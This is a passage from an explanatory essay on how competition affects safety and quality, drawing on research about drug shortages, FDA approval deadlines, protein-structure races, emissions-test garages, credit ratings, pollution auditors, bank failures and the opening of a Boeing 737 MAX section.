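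The HHI also measures concentration among firms rather than sites. If Baxter had split the same production equally among three distant plants, the HHI would have been unchanged, but the flood would have removed 20 percent of the supply instead of 60. Conversely, a market of ten equal companies would have an HHI of only 1,000, but if they all bought an ingredient from one factory, they would all stop production if that factory did.

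Baxter had all ten of the plant's production lines running again by 28 January 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Baxter IV plant restores pre-hurricane production*). In the meantime, the government arranged imports from Europe and Asia and helped to expand capacity elsewhere (Bettelheim 2025, *FDA says IV fluid shortage from hurricane is over*). FDA declared the saline shortage over on 8 August, more than ten months after the storm, but other intravenous fluids were still scarce and the agency was still working with their makers (American Hospital Association, *FDA announces end to IV saline solution shortage*).

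### Few makers and low prices

Natural disasters preceded only 5 percent of the shortages that FDA studied. But a quality problem, like a flood, can stop production at a plant, and many generics have no second plant that makes them. FDA cites research by Conti and Berndt, who found that 40 percent of generic drug markets had a single maker and that the median market had two.

Low prices could cause both shortages and a small number of makers, so finding the two together doesn't show that having few makers causes shortages. The median generic product in Berndt and colleagues' data brought in just over $300,000 in the third quarter of 2016, while expanding or modernising a plant can cost more than $100 million. A firm may respond to low prices by neglecting its factory, leaving the market, or both.

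In a literature review, OHE concludes that low prices leave generic markets with only a few makers, which raises the risk of shortages. It attributes the falling prices to factors such as tenders rather than to competition between manufacturers, because these markets are already concentrated. That distinction is not clear-cut, since a tender is itself a form of competition, and two bidders may be enough to push the price close to cost if the winner takes the whole market.

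The FDA also reviews other research that supports the idea that low prices contribute to shortages. Dave and colleagues found that low-priced generics were more likely to go into shortage than medium- and high-priced ones. Yurukoglu and colleagues studied a cut in Medicare payments for drugs such as sterile injectables, and found that shortages then rose more for drugs with a larger share of Medicare patients. This is stronger evidence than the comparison by Dave and colleagues, because the policy reduced payments for some drugs more than for others. Neither study estimates the effect of adding one more manufacturer of a drug while its price stays the same.

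In an ordinary market, a shortage would raise the price and attract new production. But the FDA found that only 18 percent of the shortage drugs had a price increase of at least 50 percent that lasted six months. Only 30 percent returned to their earlier sales volume within a year or by the end of the shortage, whichever came first. On average, three companies had approval to sell each drug but weren't selling it. More approvals would not help much if the companies that hold them still don't expect to profit from making the drug.

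### Approvals close to a deadline

Makers of new drugs have a different reason to hurry, because each month spent waiting for approval delays their sales. Patients with untreated diseases also want faster decisions. In 1992 Congress let FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their applications. In return, FDA agreed to review nine out of ten drugs by a deadline, which was 6 months for the most urgently needed drugs and 12 months, later 10, for the others. If it missed that target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

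*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) shows that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The chance then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Before the deadlines, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

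Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce their numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then acknowledged that the study had omitted four or five safety warnings, but said the FDA's own records had gaps too.

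KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, which appears on the label of drugs with serious risks. The same was true of 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original study had put the figures at 14 and 3 percent.

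These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points, so the effect could be small or very large. Carpenter counted only 28 percent of approvals as near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides used different definitions.

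The 2011 paper extends the data to 2007 and adjusts for the disease, how new the treatment was and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and be more dangerous, so Carpenter and colleagues also compared these drugs with others approved at a similar point in the review before 1992. They found much the same increase in safety problems. They suspect that reviewers short of time neglect the last stage, when the FDA settles the warnings on the label and the plans for managing risks.

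These findings concern the effect of deadlines, not competition between drug companies, since a drug with no rivals faces the same deadline as one with five. They suggest that time pressure can make a regulator less careful, whatever the structure of the market. They do not prove that the deadlines did more harm than good, because patients also gained earlier access to drugs that worked.

### How approval changes a race

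A scientist can win a race by publishing first, but a drug developer also has to convince FDA before it can sell anything. This changes the incentive to skip safety work. Suppose a developer is ahead of its rivals and is considering whether to leave out a month of tests. Let *h* be the chance that a rival overtakes it during that month, and *r* the chance that FDA would notice the missing tests and hold up the application long enough for a rival to win. The developer loses the race with probability *h* if it does the tests and with probability *r* if it doesn't. It gains by skipping them only if

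r < h

The value of the prize doesn't matter, because the developer loses the same prize either way. In the earlier example of a race against four rivals, *h* was 7.8 percent. A regulator with a 10 percent chance of catching the omission would be enough to deter it. (The calculation ignores what the developer would lose by selling a harmful drug, which gives it a further reason to do the tests.)

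The deterrent depends on how likely FDA is to detect skipped tests. If a deadline cut that chance from 10 to 5 percent, the same developer would gain by skipping them. Developers could still compete by omitting work that FDA doesn't require.

Approval can't exclude every danger in a new drug either. By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure is still consistent with a risk of 1 in 1,000. Approval before sale also comes too late to protect trial participants. Once a drug is on the market, its safety depends on the daily running of the factory, and FDA can inspect the factory only from time to time. Strict approval rules can therefore coexist with the pattern that Ball and colleagues found in recalls.

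### Matching the remedy to the problem

Ball and colleagues' result is about competition. The differences between Indian and American factories are about quality that buyers can't see, and the loss of the Baxter plant is about dependence on a single site. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality* proposes rating how well factories manage quality. Companies could choose to disclose their ratings, and buyers could require disclosure in their contracts. Well-run factories could then charge more without any change in the number of makers. But even a perfect rating would not have prevented the flood at Baxter's plant. Brookings' *Drug shortages* lists protections against that kind of loss, including a second supplier, spare capacity and stockpiles.

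More drug makers would reduce dependence on any one of them, but if buyers still chose on price alone, the extra competition could lead to more of the dangerous faults that Ball and colleagues found. Mergers might raise margins, but the merged firm would have little reason to spend the extra money on maintenance that buyers can't see, and hospitals would have one fewer alternative supplier if its factory stopped production.

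## Competition among researchers and among inspectors

Drug developers race each other, but a regulator checks their tests before they can sell anything. Scientists who race to publish face much lighter checks, and the number of rivals varies between projects, so economists can observe how competition affects the care scientists take. Other studies compare inspectors, such as garages that test car emissions, by how many rivals they have. In both settings, competition itself varies, rather than profits or the size of firms.

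### Races to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether competition makes scientists hurry. Their main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

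They expected important projects to attract the most rivals, so they needed to measure how important each project looked before work began. They predicted how each structure would rank by citations in its first three years, using only what scientists could have known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18 percent of the variation in actual rankings.

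Their quality index combines how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the finished model fits data the scientist had set aside, and the share of the protein's angles that are physically implausible. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. They recorded a race when a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public.

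Hill and Stein compare projects at the 90th percentile of expected importance with projects at the 10th. About 6 percent of the less important projects ended in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the more important ones. Scientists finished the more important projects about two and a half months sooner, when a project typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

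When Hill and Stein adjust for the size of the protein, which strongly predicts quality, the estimate shrinks by only about a tenth. This suggests that the result is not mainly due to important proteins being harder to work out. Lead scientists also produced lower-quality structures on their more important projects than on their less important ones, so careless scientists choosing prominent projects are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

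The advantage of winning these races is moderate. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that the losing team receives 21 percent fewer citations and is less likely to publish in a top journal. So a race can apparently make people hurry even when the runner-up keeps most of the reward.

### Scientists with less reason to race

Some of the structures came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less to lose if somebody else finished first. If structures of important proteins were lower in quality only because those proteins were harder to work on, these groups' structures should have shown the same pattern.

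The table shows the difference between projects of high and low expected importance for each group, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| Group | Time to completion | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| University and industry scientists | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 standard deviations lower |

The difference between the two rows, about four months and 0.4 standard deviations, is the estimated effect of competition. Hill and Stein consider this conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have cared a little about being first. The comparison would overstate the effect if important proteins were harder for university scientists in particular.

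They also use an instrumental variable, whether the protein is human. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Their structures took about two months less to complete and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. Taken literally, this means that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is implausible, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The estimate is probably too large because the archive shows only races in which both teams nearly finished, while many more scientists fear a rival.

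Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was probably working on a similar project, and told the rest that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, down 3.4 percent overall and 5 to 10 percent for repeating key experiments or running extra ones. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found a similar pattern in most of the other fields it covered. Because the groups were chosen at random, harder projects can't explain the difference between them. But the scientists reported only what they would do, and fewer than one in ten of those invited completed the larger survey.

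In a laboratory game by Tiokhin and Derex (2019), players who competed to answer first gathered less information before they guessed. The result supports the same mechanism, but it can't show whether people would slow down if one player's haste could harm everyone, because the game had no such risk.

### The cost of doing the work again

A rough protein structure may be enough to understand what the protein does, but designing a drug to fit it requires finer detail. About 35 percent of the university and industry structures in the sample fell short of a commonly suggested quality threshold for drug design.

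Later scientists produced improved structures that closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years to appear on average, while the original race had saved a few months. An improved structure usually needs new crystals and a new experiment, so the second team has to repeat most of the work.

At $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate the cost of this repetition since 1971 as

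- narrow count: 18,963 structures × $120,000 = $2.3 billion
- broad count: 54,816 structures × $120,000 = $6.6 billion

Other assumptions about the cost of a structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The lower figures are more convincing, because the broad count includes more than 30,000 repeats that didn't improve on the original. Even the narrow count may be too high, since better equipment would have led scientists to redo some structures anyway.

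Hill and Stein suggest changing when the race ends rather than reducing competition, which may also make scientists work harder and share results sooner. In the early years of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein could usually expect others to leave it alone while it worked out the structure. Several teams could compete to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain stage, and the winner could then take its time over the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now try to reduce the penalty for coming second by promising to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same result.

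### Garages that test their own customers' cars

Airline passengers and hospital patients want safety, even if they can't always recognise it. But the owner of a polluting car wants the inspector to overlook the problem, because most of the harm falls on other people, so competition for customers may reward inspectors who do their job badly.

New York State leaves emissions testing to private businesses, mostly garages that also repair cars. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

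The test fee matters much less to a garage than the repairs that may follow. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a car that needs $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year. At a typical gross margin of 50 percent, the garage earns $1,100 a year from that work, at least 40 times the test fee. Owners were 11 percent less likely to return the next year if their car had failed.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of an inspection station was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. About 7 percent of cars failed, so the increase is equivalent to roughly one in 80 failures becoming a pass. The pass rate seemed to rise most with the first rival, but it kept rising until there were about six.

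Stations might cluster where people look after their cars better, so Bennett and colleagues tested whether the effect was strongest where cheating was easiest or most profitable.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra station nearby |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 percentage points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 percentage points |
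| Stations in their first year | +0.29 percentage points |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 percentage points |
| Luxury cars | No significant change |

The difference by age of car is the most persuasive evidence. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has since been driven far enough for a valid test. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars built before 2001 but only one on newer cars, which made it harder to pass newer cars by erasing their codes. Better-kept cars in busy neighbourhoods would not explain why the effect disappears at the model year when the rule changes.

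Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, so stations had less reason to please them. New stations had few regular customers and couldn't attract more by lowering their prices. With no rivals nearby, new stations were about one percentage point stricter than established ones. On these estimates, they became more lenient than established stations only when they had at least five rivals.

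Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose, so competition shouldn't affect their pass rates. As expected, these rates didn't rise with the number of stations nearby, but they fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional one. Areas with more stations therefore probably differ in ways that the adjustments miss.

Competition also explains only part of the cheating. Earlier studies of older tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Six extra rivals, at 0.09 points each, would raise the pass rate by only about half a percentage point. A garage with no rival nearby still has reason to please a customer who may drive further.

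### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default on its debts. Pension funds and insurers rely on these ratings, but the borrower usually pays for its own rating and prefers a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

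*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to examine how the two older agencies responded. Between the first and second halves of the study, Fitch's average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air transport, trucking and related industries.

Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

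The market was still highly concentrated after Fitch's share grew from 10 to 33 percent. If Moody's and S&P divided the remaining ratings equally, the HHI would have fallen only from 4,150 to about 3,330. One more serious competitor may therefore have been enough to lower the quality of ratings. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that gave the older agencies a reason to protect their reputations, as in Klein and Leffler's model. That incentive was already weak, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating.

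Fitch does not seem to have grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where it grew fastest, and its growth was unrelated to companies' profits or borrowing. Becker and Milbourn also used Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict its later growth, so that later events in an industry couldn't influence their measure of competition. Unobserved features of an industry could still affect both its ratings and Fitch's success there, so their causal interpretation needs caution. With this problem in mind, Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the relationship between competition and ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015).

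The effect may also depend on who the new rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS itself seemed relatively lenient. Stronger pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

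### Auditors whom the plant doesn't choose

The car inspectors and the rating agencies face a similar choice. Let *p* be the added chance that an inspector loses a client by being strict, *v* the value of that client, *q* the chance that somebody detects a false report, and *L* what the inspector would then lose. Leniency pays if

p × v > q × L

More rival inspectors raise *p*, because the client can go elsewhere. New York punished cheating, but in 2010 it suspended or revoked the licences of only 175 stations, about 1.5 percent of the total. A government can increase *q* or *L*, or it can stop the client from choosing the inspector, which reduces *p* to zero.

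Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested such a reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. In a two-year experiment with the state regulator, the researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system. Each of these plants received a randomly chosen auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams re-measured pollution at a sample of plants to check the auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

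Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59 percent did. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Because the researchers chose the plants at random, this experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of garages and rating agencies. But the new system changed several things at once. Assigning auditors to plants at random and paying them centrally removed their reason to please the plants, while the re-checks made false reports riskier. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, or whether random assignment would have worked without the re-checks.

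The reform freed auditors from having to compete for the plants' business, without requiring fewer plants or audit firms. The plants could still compete for customers. A government can therefore keep many producers in an industry and still protect inspectors from the pressure to win producers' business, provided that somebody other than the producer chooses the inspector, pays the fee and checks the work.

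## Bank competition and bank failures

Competition made garages and rating agencies more lenient partly because the harm fell on other people. A bank failure also hurts outsiders. Businesses lose their source of credit, other banks lose money they had lent to it, and taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue. Bank failures are also more common than reactor meltdowns. More than 1,600 US banks failed or needed government assistance between 1980 and 1994.

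Economists have argued for decades about whether competition causes bank failures, and counting banks doesn't settle the question. Mercatus Center's *Bank Instability Concerns Asset Risk and Leverage Rather Than Size* reports that the number of US banks grew from 506 in 1834 to 30,812 in 1921, then fell by more than half by 1934 after a series of panics. But lower capital requirements had made much of that growth possible, so the banks of 1921 had both more rivals and less capital to absorb losses than earlier banks. Either could explain why so many failed.

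### Profits worth protecting

From the 1930s, US law limited where banks could open and how much interest they could pay, while the government insured deposits. Deposit insurance worked well for about fifty years, until bank failures multiplied in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argues that competition had by then eroded charter value, the present value of a bank's future profits.

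Suppose a bank's shareholders have put in capital of 8, and its charter value is *V*. Safe loans would earn the bank 2. Risky loans would earn 4 with a 90 percent chance, and otherwise lose 30 and ruin the bank. Because of limited liability, the shareholders would then lose only their 8 and the charter, and deposit insurance would cover the other 22. The risky loans are therefore worth

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × (8 + V) = 2.8 − 0.1V

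to the shareholders. This is more than 2 if *V* is below 8. A bank that earns protected profits of 1 a year has a charter value of 20 at an interest rate of 5 percent, so it makes safe loans. If competition cuts those profits to 0.3, its charter value falls to 6 and it gambles. Yet once the insurer's losses are included, the risky loans earn only 0.6 on average, compared with 2 for the safe ones.

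More capital would also stop the gamble. With 12 of their own money at stake, shareholders would choose the risky loans only if the charter value were below 4. Uninsured depositors who could see what the bank was doing would stop it too, because they would demand higher interest to cover their expected loss of 2.2. Under the US system of the time, a risky bank paid the same deposit insurance premium rate as a safe one.

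Keeley tested the argument on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 1970 and 1986. Those with a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests investors thought they were safer. But good management also raises a bank's market value, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of market power.

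### Loan rates and borrowers' choices

In Keeley's account, the bank chooses how much risk to take. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) points out that borrowers also choose how much risk to take, and that banks with market power can lead them to take more by charging higher interest rates.

Suppose a business borrows $100,000 for one of two projects. The safer one has a 98 percent chance of bringing in $125,000, and the riskier one has a 96 percent chance of bringing in $125,400. If the project fails, it brings in nothing and the owner doesn't repay the loan.

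| Loan rate | Owner's expected profit, safer project | Owner's expected profit, riskier project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19,600 | $19,584 |
| 10% | $14,700 | $14,784 |

At 5 percent interest the owner prefers the safer project, and at 10 percent the riskier one, so the higher rate doubles the chance of default. The owner pays interest only if the project succeeds, so a higher rate reduces the expected profit from the safer project more. The bank still gains from charging 10 percent, because its expected repayment rises from $102,900 to $105,600.

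On this theory, competition makes banks safer by lowering loan rates. Economists call this the competition-stability view, and Keeley's the competition-fragility view.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, show that higher loan rates can have two opposing effects on a bank's safety at once. They lead to more defaults, but the borrowers who repay also pay more, which gives the bank a larger cushion against losses. Suppose a bank has lent 100 and owes its depositors 97, and that loans in default repay nothing. The bank fails if the share of loans in default exceeds 1 − 97/(100 × (1 + loan rate)). The usual default rates in the table are invented for illustration.

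| Loan rate | Usual default rate | Default rate that ruins the bank | Second as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (many rivals) | 2% | 5.8% | 2.9 |
| 6% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 3.4 |
| 12% (few rivals) | 6% | 13.4% | 2.2 |

A bank facing moderate competition can survive the largest increase in defaults relative to its normal level. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, the risk of failure therefore tends to follow a U shape as competition increases. It falls when a monopolist first faces rivals, because borrowers become more careful, and rises again when competition has made margins thin. Two studies could find opposite effects of competition because one looked at markets with few banks and the other at markets with many.

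### Towns on either side of 6,000 inhabitants

A prosperous town attracts both banks and borrowers, so it may have many banks and rapid lending without one causing the other. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) avoids this problem by using a nineteenth-century rule. A new national bank needed at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and at least $100,000 in a larger town. When a census put a town above the threshold, the higher minimum applied only to new banks, so existing banks followed the same rules as before but had more protection from new competitors.

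The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just above and just below a cutoff on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. It covers national banks from 1867 to 1904, most of which had a single office and at most one national rival in town. In a 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues report these differences over the ten years after a census:

| Outcome | Towns just above the threshold compared with those just below | Average |
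|---|---|---|
| New national banks | 0.25 to 0.3 fewer per town | |
| Loan growth at existing banks | 13 to 15 percentage points lower | 27% |
| Failure rate of existing banks | About 5 percentage points lower | 4% |

The protected banks also held more capital relative to their loans and less collateral seized from borrowers. A fall of 5 percentage points in the failure rate is larger than the average rate, so it is possible only if banks just below the threshold failed unusually often. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

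The change in lending appeared even in towns where the number of banks stayed the same throughout the decade, and it began soon after the census, before many new banks could have opened. Carlson and colleagues conclude that where opening a new bank was easy, existing banks lent more to discourage newcomers. The threat of competition therefore affected banks' behaviour without any change in concentration.

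Protected banks were safer, but their towns had lower farm output per person and, after 1880, less capital invested in manufacturing. The study measures failures of individual small-town banks, so it can't show whether a country with fewer, larger banks would have fewer financial crises.

### When states let in each other's banks

For most of the twentieth century, US states barred banks based in other states. Between 1982 and 1995, the states removed these barriers in an irregular sequence. California, for instance, first admitted banks from six states in 1987 and added others in later years. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) use this sequence to measure the competition each bank faced.

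The researchers assume that a bank expands more readily to nearby places. When California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California therefore faced more new competition than those in the north. This lets the researchers compare banks within the same state and year, so a local recession or a change in state law can't explain the difference.

In a 2017 version covering 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995, Jiang and colleagues measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price fluctuated. Going from low competition (the 25th percentile) to high (the 75th) multiplied this volatility by

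exp(0.59 × 0.82) = 1.62

The reported increase of 48 percent is the change in the logarithm. Profits as a share of assets fell by about half a percentage point, and charter values also fell. Banks earned more of their income from activities other than lending and became more likely to lend to customers they hadn't served before. These results fit Keeley's theory, but the study doesn't count failures, and a volatile share price only indicates that a bank might fail.

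When Jiang and colleagues instead used each state's banking HHI, they found no significant relationship with risk. They also cite earlier research by Jayaratne and Strahan, which found that removing legal barriers increased concentration. Competition could increase while the market became more concentrated, because successful banks grew and bought others.

Other evidence on deregulation points the other way. States also lifted limits on opening branches, and the Cato Institute's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* reports that loan losses then fell sharply, largely because well-run banks expanded by taking business from badly run ones. The gains from letting in banks from other states were smaller and less certain. Branching also lets a bank spread its loans over more places, so the fall in losses can't all be credited to competition. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) found that banks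 responded to deregulation by aiming for higher capital ratios, which would offset some of the extra risk. Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no trade-off between competition and stability.

The nineteenth-century study has the cleanest comparison and measures actual failures, so it deserves the most weight on whether easier entry endangers existing banks. It can't show whether its result holds for large modern banks with many branches.

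### Why countries differ

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013), in *Bank competition and stability*, compared many countries and found that competition had very different effects on banks' fragility. It did more harm in countries with

- more generous deposit insurance
- tighter limits on the kinds of business banks could do
- better systems for sharing information about borrowers
- more developed stock exchanges
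- less fragile banking systems to begin with.

Deposit insurance fits the numerical example above, since insured depositors have no reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank. Information sharing may matter because it removes the extra profit a bank can earn when only it knows its borrowers' records. The World Bank's *Bank Competition and Stability* describes Beck's argument that regulation and supervision affect fragility more than competition does.

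Countries also change their rules in response to bank failures. Quincy and Xu (2026) found that US states made it harder to open a bank during the boom of the 1920s and easier during the Great Depression. The states with the worst failures were the most likely to relax their rules, because the crisis had destroyed the profits that gave existing banks a reason to defend those rules. Someone comparing entry rules with failures in those years could therefore conclude that looser rules caused the failures, when the failures had led states to loosen the rules.

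### Banks too large to fail

Concentration should make banks more careful if it protects their profits, but it also creates banks that governments are afraid to close. When a large bank fails, it can bring down other banks that lent to it. It may also have to sell its assets quickly, which lowers the value of similar assets elsewhere, and frightened depositors may withdraw money from healthy banks too.

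Creditors who expect a rescue charge less for risk. In the example above, uninsured depositors would want an extra 2.2 to cover their expected loss, which makes the gamble unprofitable. If they think the government is 80 percent likely to protect them, they want only 0.44. The gamble is then worth 2.36 − 0.1*V* to shareholders, so a bank with a charter value below 3.6 takes it. If the rescue also preserves the shareholders' charter, even a valuable charter gives them little reason to be careful.

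In 1984 US regulators protected all the depositors of Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks. An official told Congress that some other banks were also too big to fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990) found that those banks' share prices rose in response, while other banks' fell. Brewer and Jagtiani (2013) studied eight mergers that took banks above $100 billion in assets, and estimated that the buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in total to become big enough to expect a rescue. Some of the private benefit of a merger may therefore come at the public's expense.

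Competition might still add to the danger of a general crisis. Jiang and colleagues used share prices to estimate how much each bank contributed to the riskiness of the whole system, and found that this rose with competition as well. But they compared banks exposed to different amounts of competition within an existing system, rather than comparing a system of many small banks with one of a few very large ones.

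### The failures of 2023

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. More than 90 percent of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit of $250,000, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Signature Bank failed two days later. The government did not protect the shareholders of either bank, but it protected all deposits to prevent further runs, even though neither bank was among the country's largest.

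It is hard to attribute Silicon Valley Bank's failure to either weak or strong competition. A US Federal Reserve review blamed the bank's managers for neglecting basic risks and the Fed's own supervisors for acting too slowly. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2023) estimated that a tenth of US banks had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but only 1 percent relied more heavily on uninsured deposits.

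The episode shows a limit to the protection that charter value offers. Much of a bank's future profit comes from paying depositors less than the market rate of interest. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2023), in *Banking on Uninsured Deposits*, point out that this profit disappears if the depositors leave. A bank's charter can therefore lose almost all its value from one week to the next, just when the bank's owners most need a reason not to gamble.

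*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) traced US bank failures back to 1863 and found that failing banks had typically expanded quickly before their losses mounted. This longer record fits the evidence from small towns better, because Carlson and colleagues found that lending grew faster where entry was easier. But banks also expand quickly for reasons other than competition, so rapid growth before a failure doesn't prove that competition caused it.

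The failures also increased concentration. Many depositors moved their money to the largest banks, and in May 2023 regulators sold the failed First Republic Bank to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank. US law normally stops a bank with more than 10 percent of the nation's deposits from buying another, but it makes an exception for failing banks. A study that only related concentration to later stability could attribute the stability to concentration when it came from closing a weak bank.

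### What depends on the rules of banking

Keeley's main point applies to any firm with future profits to lose, and it doesn't require deposit insurance. In the towns that Carlson and colleagues studied, easier entry led to more bank failures even though there was no deposit insurance, central bank or prospect of a rescue. Shareholders of a failed national bank could even have to pay in additional money, up to the face value of their shares.

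Deposit insurance probably makes competition increase bank risk more, as the comparison between countries suggests. An insured bank can take more risk and still attract deposits at the usual rate, whereas an ordinary company may have to pay its lenders more. Results from modern banking could therefore overstate how much competition would increase risk in an industry whose creditors watch it closely.

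Modern regulators require banks to hold more capital when they have more assets or riskier ones, which keeps the owners' money at stake even when competition has reduced their profits. The nineteenth-century capital minimum was a fixed sum for opening a bank, so it restricted entry but didn't make an existing bank hold more capital as it grew. An industry with no capital rule lacks this protection, so competition could do more harm there than in a well-regulated banking system.

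Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism is harder to apply outside banking because it depends on customers taking more risk when prices rise. A higher air fare doesn't lead passengers to make the aircraft less safe. Bank runs also have few parallels in other industries, since few other firms owe so much money repayable on demand.

A company can expect a government rescue even without deposit insurance or the threat of a run. The US government rescued General Motors, a car maker, in 2009 because officials feared what its collapse would do to suppliers and jobs.

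## What accident investigations show about dominant firms

Statistical studies can show that banks or airlines took more risk under certain conditions, but they rarely show how people came to take those risks. Accident investigators can often find out, because they can demand internal documents and question the people involved. Their reports trace decisions at Boeing, which was part of a duopoly, at the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose operator had a regional monopoly, and at ValuJet, an airline in a competitive market.

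### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights, that sensor gave false readings. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

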